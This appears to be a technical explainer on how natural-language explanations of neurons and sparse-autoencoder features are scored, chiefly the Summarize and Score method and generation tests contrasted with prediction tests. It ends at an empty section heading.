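# Scoring explanations of model behaviour with generated related and unrelated inputs

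## What is being explained, and two ways to test an explanation

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind current language and image models. Much of it produces short explanations of one small part of a network, such as "this neuron responds to expressions of disbelief". Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write hundreds of thousands of these explanations, far too many for people to check. In one automatic check, a language model writes some texts that fit the explanation and some that do not. The researcher feeds both to the network and scores how much more strongly the part responds to the texts that fit. The meaning of this score depends on exactly what the explanation describes and on how the check differs from the main alternative, in which a model predicts the part's responses to existing texts.

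### Components and their responses

The part under study, called a component here, can be almost anything that takes an input and returns a single number, called its response. In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) define what they explain as any function from text to one continuous number, such as a neuron or a statistical model of a brain region. The researcher needs access only to the function's inputs and outputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use an equivalent definition that also covers image models, where a component may be a neuron, a channel or a weighted sum of neurons. They exclude larger parts such as attention heads, whose output is not one number.

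A neuron in a language model does not quite fit the definition, because it returns a number at every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers have to combine these into a single number, usually by taking the average, as Singh and colleagues do, or the maximum. Suppose a neuron returns 0 at nine tokens of a sentence and 8 at the tenth. The average is 0.8 and the maximum is 8. If the sentence had ten more tokens at which the neuron returned 0, the average would fall to 0.4 but the maximum would still be 8. Averaging therefore favours components that respond throughout a passage, while taking the maximum favours those that respond to a single word.

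According to Oikarinen and colleagues, an explanation should approximate this function in terms a person can understand, so it must account for both the inputs that produce a high response and those that do not. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat. "Animal" includes every picture that produces a strong response, but it is too broad because it also includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

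### Features, sparse autoencoders and polysemanticity

Much recent work explains features rather than neurons. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Given the token "dog", a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers also use "feature" for the direction in activation space that is supposed to carry the property, which is the sense used here. A direction is a fixed set of weights on the activations at some layer. The weighted sum is one number, so a feature can be treated as a component, as a neuron can. The direction may not match any property a person could name.

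Many of the features that researchers explain come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers f(h), one per feature and nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Standard training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used SAEs with up to 131,000 features on the model Gemma 2 9B, with a few dozen active at a time. Researchers still dispute how useful SAEs are. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, cite evidence that two SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds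 learn different features, and that SAEs do not consistently beat simpler baselines on practical tasks.

Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual account is that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so several features have to share a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a neuron as responding to "A or B or C", so an explanation that mentions only A is too narrow even if the neuron responds strongly to every instance of A. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), whose *FADE* framework evaluates descriptions of features, accept a component with several unrelated meanings as long as the description covers them all. Singh and colleagues concede that their method assumes a component has a concise description.

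### Where candidate explanations come from

The standard method is to collect the inputs that produce the strongest responses and have a language model summarise them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it at OpenAI to all 307,200 neurons in one set of layers of GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest response at any single token, along with the response at every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. Paulo and colleagues show the summarising model forty 32-token excerpts with the active tokens marked, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features.

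The resulting explanation is a hypothesis. For example, a neuron's top excerpts might all resemble "I can't believe he said that" and "I don't believe a word of it". "Expressions of disbelief", "surprise" and "the word *believe*" would all be fair summaries. Each implies a strong response on every excerpt that the summarising model saw, so testing on those excerpts can't show which is right. Testing on other sentences can. "You must be joking" expresses disbelief without using the word, "We believe in hard work" contains the word but no disbelief, and "What a lovely surprise" expresses only surprise.

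Real features show the same ambiguity. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose top excerpts were about buffers in the sense of things that separate or protect, and the explanation generated from those excerpts covered only that meaning. Excerpts from the feature's whole range of responses also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. A judge classified excerpts with 93% accuracy using the explanation generated from this wider sample, compared with 74% using the first explanation. Wider sampling does not always help, though. For a feature about food and leftovers, the summarising model produced a vague explanation about prepositions and articles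 from the wider sample, and accuracy was 54%, compared with 89% for the explanation from top excerpts.

Checking a summary against more top examples would not help much either, because top examples make up a very small portion of a neuron's activations, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues for image models. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a system that treats explanations as hypotheses, proposing competing ones and testing them against each other. They report better explanations than a single summary gives.

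### Prediction tests

In a prediction test, the inputs already exist, usually as excerpts from a corpus, and the researcher has recorded the component's responses to them. A judge, nearly always a language model, receives the explanation and the inputs but not the responses, and predicts how the component responded. This test has three common forms.

Simulation is the method of Bills and colleagues. The judge predicts a response for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted responses s and the actual ones a:

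r = mean[(a − ā)(s − s̄)] / (σₐ σₛ)

Here ā and s̄ are averages, and σₐ and σₛ are standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the component, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Given the explanation "expressions of disbelief", the judge should predict high values for "can't believe" and zeros throughout a weather report. In announcing the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 but said that the vast majority scored poorly. Among the possible reasons it gave were that some neurons are polysemantic and that some represent concepts people have no word for. *LINE* (2026) applies the method to image models, with one prediction per image.

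Simulation is expensive, so researchers usually run it on a small sample, half top-activating excerpts and half random ones, which makes the scores less accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues made correct descriptions of neurons too broad by adding random inputs until each description covered twice as many. With ordinary sampling, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons, as it should. When half the sample was top-activating excerpts, it fell for only 60%. This probably explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident GPT-4 explanations when it applied a stricter standard, that a neuron should activate on all and only the inputs that fit its explanation.

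Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives. In detection, the judge sees a few whole excerpts and labels each as active or inactive. In fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked, such as "can't believe" rather than "he said". They estimated the cost of each method for 100 excerpts per feature, with Llama 70B as the judge.

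| Form | What the judge returns | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tokens at once | a number for every token | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | a number for every token | 496,900 | $18,700 |
| Detection | yes or no for each excerpt | 17,000 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | yes or no for each marked excerpt | 19,600 | $676 |

Fuzzing, detection and simulation can give the same explanation very different scores. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the verb when fuzzing marked it, but detection has no marks, and many sentences contain a verb of that kind. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the judge also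 had to identify which part of the address mattered. On 81 explanations that people had also rated, fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Generation tests

In a generation test, a helper model writes new sentences that fit the explanation, called related inputs. Given "expressions of disbelief", it might write "You expect me to swallow that?" The researcher runs these sentences through the model being explained and records the component's responses, so no judge has to predict them. Most versions also run unrelated inputs, such as "The library closes at six", and compute a contrastive score, which compares the responses to the two sets. Summarize and Score, the method of Singh and colleagues, uses the difference between the two average responses. Puri and colleagues measure how reliably related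 inputs get stronger responses than ordinary text does, and call this clarity.

EleutherAI tried a version with no unrelated inputs, in which a model writes ten sentences for each explanation and the score is the number that activate the feature. Across 300 explanations, a significant fraction did not yield activating sentences. EleutherAI could not tell whether the explanations lacked critical context or the model wrote poor sentences, and every generation test has this ambiguity.

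The two kinds of test catch different mistakes. Suppose the disbelief neuron really responds to the word "believe". If most of the disbelief in the corpus sample happens to contain that word, a judge will predict the responses fairly well and the explanation will pass. A generation test exposes the error if the helper model writes "You must be joking", but not if it writes ten variations on "I can't believe it". Suppose instead that the neuron responds to surprise of every sort. Sentences of disbelief all get strong responses, the library sentence gets none, and the generation test gives a high score to an explanation that is too narrow. A prediction test is more likely to catch this mistake, because the corpus will include happy surprises that activate the neuron strongly but that the judge will call inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues point out more generally that generated inputs cover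 only part of what a component responds to, which biases the scores towards explanations that are too specific.

### What each kind of test depends on

A prediction test needs a corpus in which the component is active often enough to study. For the 131,000-feature SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that in an average layer 30% of features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. Random inactive excerpts also rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random inactive excerpt will seldom contain the word "stop" at all.

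The choice of judge also matters. Puri and colleagues had various models rate how clearly texts expressed a concept. On the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear cases, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters agreed 21% of the time, while one with 70 billion parameters agreed 93% of the time.

van der Ben and colleagues measured how far scores move when only the set-up changes. Their statistic is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where anything below 0.5 counts as poor. When they drew a fresh set of active examples from the same corpus, the figure for simulation was about zero on both models they tried, and for detection it was 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores over many features mostly held steady, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem. Two models is a small base, and all four of the scores they studied use existing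 text, so the result gives no reason to think generation tests are any more stable.

A generation test needs no labelled corpus, only a way to run the component on new inputs, which helps when the thing it responds to is rare. The weak point is the model that writes the inputs. EleutherAI notes that for the "stop" feature, a model might write only sentences with "don't" and never try "won't". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) say in *Semantic Regexes* that natural-language descriptions can be vague and inconsistent, and a vague description gives the model a lot of freedom in what to write. The sets of inputs also tend to be small, at around 5 to 20 samples according to Puri and colleagues.

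In one of their cases, the two kinds of test give very different results. A feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description does well on existing text because the passages that draw strong responses do contain the word "belt". It fails as an instruction because a helper model writes about belts and misses the idiom. Puri and colleagues also looked at the 10% of features with the best simulation scores in a set of descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B. Clarity was only marginally better for these features than in the full sample, and more of their strong responses came from text unrelated to the description.

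Both kinds of test concern the inputs that trigger a component, but for some components it is more useful to know their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Finding this effect requires steering, which means changing the feature's activation while the model runs and watching the output.

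## The Summarize and Score method, step by step

Summarize and Score (SASC) is a generation test that also produces the explanations it tests. Singh and colleagues presented it in 2023 at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They hoped that splitting the work into two simple tasks, summarising and writing test inputs, would reduce the helper model's errors. They tried the method on artificial components with a known explanation, parts of the 2018 language model BERT, and recordings of brain activity.

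### Step one: writing five candidates

The researcher lists every distinct three-word sequence in a corpus, runs each one through the component without its surrounding sentence, and ranks the sequences by how strongly the component responds. SASC picks 30 sequences at random from the top 50, so that the summary does not depend too heavily on the very top of the list. The researcher asks the helper model what theme these 30 share, and it produces five candidate explanations. For the disbelief neuron, the 30 sequences might include "can't believe he", "you're kidding me" and "believe a word".

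This step takes most of the computing because the work grows in proportion to the number of distinct sequences. WikiText, the corpus that Singh and colleagues used for BERT, contains about 9.2 million of them. A sample may be enough, since the quality of the explanations for the artificial components levelled off at about 100,000 sequences, roughly 1% of WikiText's total. The corpus also limits which explanations can come up. If it contains no mathematics, the helper model has no mathematical phrases to summarise.

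### Step two: scoring the candidates

The method prompts the helper model twice for each candidate, once with "Generate 10 phrases that are similar to the concept of" and once with "Generate 10 phrases that are not similar to the concept of", each followed by the candidate. A short script turns the replies into plain lowercase lists. This gives 20 test strings per candidate, half related and half unrelated, and 100 per component. Singh and colleagues call the strings sentences, although the prompts ask for phrases.

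The researcher runs all the strings through the component f and computes

score = (mean of f(Text⁺) − mean of f(Text⁻)) / σ_f

where Text⁺ is the related strings, Text⁻ is the unrelated strings, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the component's responses over the corpus. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score, along with the score itself. The unrelated strings should be neutral text, and Singh and colleagues warn that a helper model that writes them badly can bias the result.

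A score of 1 means the average response to related text is one standard deviation higher than the average response to unrelated text. Suppose responses average 1.1 on the related strings and 0.2 on the unrelated strings, and σ_f is 0.5. The score is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The score is negative if the average response is higher on the unrelated strings.

The score has no fixed maximum, and its range depends on how often the component is active. If a component returns 1 on half the corpus and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is 0.5 and a perfect explanation scores 2. If it returns 1 on only one sequence in a thousand, the standard deviation is about 0.03 and a perfect explanation scores about 32. The score is therefore safer for choosing between candidate explanations of one component than for comparing different components.

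The code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *automated-brain-explanations*, includes a toy example that shows why the second step is needed. The component returns the length of a string, and the corpus is a list of eight short strings. The three longest are "hippopotamus", "elephant" and "rhinoceros", so a summary of the top inputs will probably say "animals". If the helper model then writes "cat" and "dog" as related strings, the low score will reveal the mistake. But if it writes the names of large animals again, the wrong explanation will pass.

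### Recovering explanations that are already known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron, so Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial components for their main experiment. They used Instructor, a model that turns a text into a vector, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Each component has a keyphrase, such as "physics" or "sarcasm". For a text x, it returns

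f(x) = −‖e(x) − e(keyphrase)‖

where e(x) is the embedding of x. The response is highest, close to 0, when the text means much the same as the keyphrase, and it falls as the meaning moves away. As a check, they wrote five phrases by hand for each keyphrase, and the components reliably responded more strongly to phrases for their own keyphrase than to phrases for the others.

The keyphrases came from 54 text datasets with short descriptions. Four keyphrases appear twice. For example, a dataset of texts in favour of environmentalism and a dataset of texts against it both received the keyphrase "environmentalism". A component depends only on its keyphrase, so the experiment covers 50 different components, four of which have two datasets each.

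SASC ran in three settings. In the default setting, the three-word sequences came from the component's own dataset, which was certain to contain relevant phrases. In the restricted setting, they came from a dataset chosen at random from the 54. The noisy setting used the default sequences but added random noise with a standard deviation of 3σ_f to every response in step one. The baseline was SASC without step two, so it summarised the top sequences but did not use scores to choose among the summaries.

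| Setting | Correct without scoring | Correct with scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 75% | 88% |
| Restricted corpus | 54% | 67% |
| Noisy responses | 46% | 68% |

These figures are averages over the 54 components and three runs, with standard errors of 2 to 4 percentage points. Since the baseline lacks only the scoring step, the 13-point gain in the first two settings is a fair measure of what scoring adds. SASC did 21 points worse with the restricted corpus, and scoring could not make up for this because it can only choose among the candidates from step one.

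The 22-point gain in the noisy setting is harder to interpret because step two used clean responses, whereas a naturally noisy component would be noisy in both steps. With ten strings on each side, noise of 3σ_f in every response would give the score a standard error of 3 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 1.3, which would often be enough to rank a worse candidate above a better one. The result therefore shows that a clean test can make up for poor summaries, but not that the method is robust to noise.

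### How strict was the grading?

Singh and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it was essentially equivalent to the known one. They first checked each explanation against a list of accepted words, then read the results and corrected errors, which were relatively rare. Some lists are generous. "Grammatical" and "ungrammatical" share one that includes "punctuation", and the one for "rescue" includes "help". For "atheistic", they accepted an explanation that covered atheism, theism and religious beliefs. The 88% is therefore closer to the rate of finding the right topic than of finding a precise description.

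An automatic check also compared each explanation with all 54 known answers, using a different embedding model. The correct answer was the closest match 81.5% of the time and among the two closest 88.9% of the time. Some of the 54 answers are near-duplicates, which probably accounts for part of the difference. This check therefore gives no sign that the hand grading was badly inflated.

SASC failed on some components, explaining "ungrammatical" as "language", "derogatory" as "negative language and criticism", and "subjective" as "art and expression". Singh and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Three words are often too few to show whether a sentence is grammatical, and some artificial components may represent their keyphrase imperfectly.

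### Varying the settings and the helper model

Accuracy in the default setting did not depend much on sequence length or the choice of helper model. Singh and colleagues got 81.5% with two-word sequences and 88.9% with four-word sequences. They then replaced their helper model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003, with the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Accuracy was 87.0% when LLaMA-2 wrote the summaries and 85.2% when it wrote the test strings. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, neither figure is clearly different from the original 88.3%. Two older approaches did far worse. Using gradients to construct inputs that the component responds to strongly gave 9% accuracy, and matching the top sequences to topics from a topic model gave 11%.

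An appendix reports tests of helper models of increasing size, the GPT-3 models Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Explanations generally became more similar to the known answer as the models got larger. However, the measure used the most similar of the five candidates, whether or not it would have scored highest. The test therefore shows that larger models write better summaries, but not whether they write better test strings. The only evidence on that is the LLaMA-2 result.

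High-scoring explanations were more often right in all three settings. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the helper model writes useful test strings. It also supports using the score as a rough guide to which explanations to trust. But the test conditions were favourable. Unlike many real neurons, every artificial component responds to one idea that fits in a short phrase, and its response falls off smoothly with distance in meaning.

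In the default setting, the score seems to have depended mostly on the related strings. Singh and colleagues ran the strings for each explanation through every component and found that components responded selectively to the strings for their own explanation. This selectivity weakened slightly when they subtracted the responses to unrelated strings, possibly because most unrelated text is about equally far from any given keyphrase, so subtracting it adds noise and little information.

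### Explaining parts of BERT

The BERT experiment used transformer factors, which Yun and colleagues found in 2021 with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Each of the 1,500 factors is a direction in BERT's activations and can be active to a different degree in each of the model's 13 layers. To get one number for a text, Singh and colleagues averaged BERT's activations at one layer over all the tokens and computed how much of the factor the average contained.

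The average score over all layers was 1.77. For comparison, when the researchers later sorted the explanations by topic, they dropped those that scored below 1 as less likely to be correct.

Yun and colleagues had already written 31 explanations of factors by hand. Singh and colleagues ran these through step two and scored them in the same way as SASC's. SASC's explanations had a mean score of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human ones, and scored higher on 61% of the factors. Singh and colleagues conclude that SASC's explanations can be of similar quality to human ones, but caution that the generated text may bias the comparison.

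The design of the comparison also favours SASC. For each factor, SASC generated five explanations and kept the one with the highest score, while the human explanations had no such selection. Even if the two sources were equally good, the best of five explanations would tend to score higher than a single one, partly because some candidates get test strings that happen to raise their score.

The wording of the human explanations also put them at a disadvantage. Yun and colleagues wrote them as notes for readers, but step two used them as prompts. For example, the explanation "past tense" scored −0.77. A helper model asked to write phrases similar to the concept of past tense might well write about the past instead of in the past tense.

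Singh and colleagues published all 31 pairs of scores, so readers can check how solid the difference is. SASC's explanation scored higher for 19 factors and the human one for 12. A fair coin would give 19 or more heads in 31 tosses about 14% of the time, so the win rate alone is weak evidence. The difference in means depends on two factors for which SASC scored 11.19 and 9.83. Without those two, the mean is 0.99 for SASC and 1.11 for the human explanations.

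The score of 9.83 may not be evidence for SASC's explanation, which was about different aspects of culture, such as art, music and literature. The human explanation of the same factor was "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)", meaning lists of nouns, and it scored −0.83. A helper model asked to write phrases about aspects of culture could easily produce lists of nouns. If it did, the high score would support the human explanation at least as much as SASC's.

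For another factor, two explanations with nearly the same meaning received very different scores. In layer 4, the human explanation "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 4.44, while SASC's "leaving or being left" scored 0.90. In layer 2, the same explanations scored 5.30 and 0.91. Both differences are at least six times the difference between the overall means. Perhaps the human wording led the helper model to use the word "left" more often.

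### The decline with depth

SASC's scores tended to fall from BERT's early layers to its later ones, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the method explains early layers better. When the 31 published pairs are grouped by layer, SASC's scores fall in the same way, and the scores of the human explanations fall even more.

| Layers | Factors | Median score, SASC | Median score, human | Factors where SASC scored higher |
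|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 9 | 1.87 | 3.68 | 5 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 12 |
| All | 31 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 19 |

Most of SASC's wins come from layer 10, where explanations from both sources usually score close to zero. In nine of its twelve wins there, SASC's explanation scored below 1, the threshold Singh and colleagues used to drop doubtful explanations. In the early layers, where scores are high enough to be informative, the human explanations have the higher median. Nine factors are too few to prove that people did better, but these results undercut any claim that SASC did.

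The decline in the human scores also suggests that the summaries are not the only problem in later layers. Many of the human explanations for layer 10 describe structure, such as "Attributive Clauses", "Transition sentence" and "Repetitive structure detector". Short phrases on a theme are unlikely to reproduce these patterns, so a correct explanation could score near zero in step two. The human explanations might also be wrong, and the scores cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

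### A check without generated text

Singh and colleagues also tested the BERT explanations without generated strings. They trained a simple classifier on each of three datasets, using all 19,500 factors from the 13 layers as inputs. They read the explanations of the 25 inputs with the largest weights and counted how many were relevant to the task. If the explanations are right, a classifier of news topics, for example, should rely on factors about sport and business.

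The share of relevant explanations was 96% for news topics, 44% for the sentiment of film reviews and 35% for emotions in tweets. Among the ten inputs with the largest weights, the shares were 100%, 80% and 50%. Relevance therefore rises with the weight the classifier gives an input, as it should if the explanations carry real information.

But the 96% overstates the evidence. The appendix lists all 25 news inputs for only one run. Ten of them are the same factor at different layers, and nine of those ten have explanations about sports teams. The list also includes "such", "activity or process" and "end with the word until", which have no obvious connection to news topics. In the emotion task, the input with the largest weight has the explanation "types of road interchanges". That explanation may be wrong, or it may be correct and the classifier may be relying on an accidental pattern in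 the tweets.

### Limits and later helper models

SASC assumes that a component has a concise description, and it covers only the inputs that draw the strongest responses. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the sequences differently to describe the rest of a component's behaviour, but did not test this. The method also misses patterns that need a long context or depend on position in a text, because step one uses such short sequences. The documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms describes SASC as simpler and faster than OpenAI's simulation method and better at finding meanings from limited data, but worse at patterns that depend on word order. If the helper model cannot summarise or write well enough, Singh and colleagues advise treating the output as candidate explanations for a person to check.

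OpenAI announced that it would shut down the helper model text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, along with the four models from the appendix test of model size, according to a notice that a user reposted on its forum. Nobody can now repeat the original experiments exactly, although the LLaMA-2 results suggest that the method did not depend on one particular model.

Researchers have since moved to newer models. For example, van der Ben and colleagues use Google's Gemini Flash as the judge in their prediction tests. The design of step two has changed less. For each explanation, *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. It takes the feature's highest value at any token as the response to a text, whereas SASC's BERT experiment averaged over tokens. It then averages the responses in each set of five.

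## Generating inputs that fit the explanation

SASC's helper model writes ten short phrases for each explanation. Later generation tests use sentences or longer texts, and their prompts contain more instructions. These choices matter because a good explanation can score low if the texts are narrow or clumsy, and texts full of the right keywords can raise the score of a bad one.

### Length, number and variety

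A short phrase contains little besides the concept, so the cause of a response is fairly clear. A sentence or passage gives the component context and is closer to ordinary text, but it has more unrelated words that could cause a response. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) prompts for one complete, grammatical English sentence at a time. Boggust and colleagues use a prompt adapted from the FADE framework to request texts of varying style, tone, length and structure. One example in the prompt contains deliberate typing errors.

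Boggust and colleagues use 50 texts for each explanation, whereas *SAEExplainer* uses five. One odd text changes the share of successes by 20 percentage points when there are five texts, but by only 2 when there are 50. Using more texts helps only if they differ from one another.

One way to get variety is to include the earlier sentences in each new request and ask for a different one, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* does. Another is to ask for all the texts at once. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found that one request for ten texts produced more variety than several separate requests, presumably because the model could see what it had already written.

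### Naming a concept or expressing it

Prompts also differ on whether the text should contain the words of the explanation. The prompt in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* tells the helper model to cover all the key terms in the description. The FADE prompt tells it that the text need not state the concept. The author wrote the sentences in this table to test the explanation "expressions of disbelief".

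| Test sentence | Relation to the explanation | Another possible cause of a strong response |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't believe they cancelled the match." | expresses disbelief in stock words | the word "believe" |
| "Oh sure, and I'm the Queen of Spain." | expresses disbelief without the usual words | sarcasm |
| "No way." | expresses disbelief with no context | refusals |
| "He read the letter twice, checked the date and rang the bank to ask whose money it was." | implies disbelief through behaviour | banking |
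| "The essay is about belief and disbelief in Victorian novels." | names disbelief but does not express it | the word or the topic |

If the component responds to the first four sentences but not the last, the explanation looks good. If it responds only to the first and last, it is probably detecting a word.

Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that responds to variants of the phrase "expected to". Its prose description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One person who read this description wanted a sentence that would not activate the feature, so they wrote one about someone who did not know what "expected to" means. The sentence activated the feature strongly, so the phrase can activate the feature without indicating anticipation.

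### From many tokens to one number

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a component's responses at different tokens by taking the maximum, which depends less on the length of a text and on how often a cue is repeated. Boggust and colleagues also ignore the special token at the start of a text.

Some tests then turn the maximum into a pass or a fail. In *SAGE* (2025), a sentence passes if its highest response is more than half the highest response in the feature's top ten examples. If the highest response in those examples is 80, a sentence whose highest response is 30 fails. Tian and colleagues count any activity as a success, so the same sentence would pass their test.

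When *SAEExplainer* chooses explanations to train on, it scores each one by its most successful text. If five texts get maximum responses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60, the training score is 60, even though the average is 12 and only one of the five passes the *SAGE* threshold. An explanation can therefore score well even if its texts don't reliably activate the feature.

### How a sound explanation can fail

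A helper model may write only the most familiar examples of a concept. Tian and colleagues found that two generated texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, ending at the activating token, 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two real excerpts that activated the feature. Familiar examples sometimes fail to activate the feature. In feature absorption, for example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active instead. If the helper model illustrates "mathematics" with ten algebra sentences, all ten may fail even though the explanation is right about most mathematical text.

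A loosely worded explanation can also lead the helper model to write inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. For one feature, *SAEExplainer* compares its own explanation, which refers to the programming language Dart, with an existing one, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The existing explanation partly fits, since Dart is a programming language. But the helper model used it to write a sentence about buttons on an HTML page, and the feature's response to it was 0.

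The component may also need context that a short text lacks. In a user study by Boggust and colleagues, participants wrote their own test phrases. One feature responds to days of the week within full sentences, but many participants tested it with a single word such as "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

Tian and colleagues found the same problem in real text. They cut excerpts that activated a feature down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. In SAEs with about a million features, 79% of the features stayed inactive on more than a tenth of their own shortened excerpts. Generated texts often provide even less context. In around 30% of them, five or fewer tokens came before the word that the helper model expected to activate the feature. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but failures were more common when the lead-in was short.

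### When a keyword is enough

The opposite error occurs when a few words activate the component regardless of what the text means. Ma and colleagues studied features that respond more strongly to reasoning than to other text, which a researcher could easily call reasoning features. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. They tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the strongest effect, which makes a high figure more likely. Even so, an explanation such as "reasoning" would score well in a generation test if the helper model filled its texts with "wait" and "let's consider".

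*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses two sets of passages to separate a kind of reasoning from the words that usually signal it. The first set expresses the reasoning without those words, and the second contains the words without the reasoning. For backtracking, where a writer revises an earlier step, the first set leaves out words such as "wait". Features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5% of these passages, while a feature from an SAE trained on longer chunks of text detected 66%.

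Keywords can also give an explanation credit for details that do not matter. *SAEExplainer*'s explanation of the Dart feature lists the language, a library, a file, a class and two programming terms. The helper model fitted nearly all of them into one sentence, which produced a response of 135.54, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.589. If only one of the listed terms activates the feature, the whole explanation will still get a high score. To find out which terms matter, a researcher would need to test them in separate sentences.

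### Writing from examples instead of an explanation

When a text fails to activate a feature, the explanation, the text or the feature itself may be at fault. SAE features, unlike neurons, are learned approximations and may be poor ones. Tian and colleagues therefore leave out the explanation and have a helper model write texts similar to those that activate the feature. They define sensitivity as the probability that the feature is active on such texts. A feature that activates only on harmful requests still has low sensitivity if it misses many of them.

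For each feature, the method collects 15 activating excerpts from 2 million tokens of text: the ten with the highest responses, and five sampled with stronger responses more likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1-mini reads shortened versions with the activating tokens marked, then writes new texts. Its prompt tells it to keep what the excerpts have in common and vary only what differs between them. For a feature that responds to "resource" in programming text, one excerpt asks about the Java equivalent of JavaScript's resource folder, and one generated text asks how to configure the resource directory in a Python application. The sensitivity score is the fraction of ten generated texts that activate the feature.

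The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that had too few excerpts or often failed to activate on their own shortened excerpts, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a prediction test, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts they should have responded to, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth.

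A prediction test can easily fail to detect this, because random inactive excerpts rarely include the harmful requests that a feature does not activate on. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and the prediction score was only 0.24.

The failed texts might have been poor imitations, so human annotators rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed, 24 were real activating excerpts and 16 were texts written for other features. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real excerpts, and judged only one failed text unrelated. The samples are too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points, and at least one annotator was also an author. Still, poor imitation is unlikely to account for most of the failures. Some texts may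 have failed because they had too little text before the activating words. Of the eight features with a prediction score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, three had generated texts that began with the activating words.

Combining this method with an ordinary generation test would help locate a fault. If texts written from the examples activate a feature but texts written from the explanation do not, the explanation is probably the problem. If both fail, the feature probably covers only part of the concept that its examples suggest. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automatically written descriptions to the prompt, and the texts became less likely to activate the feature. They think this happened because some descriptions were too general or imprecise.

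### Paraphrases and TopK autoencoders

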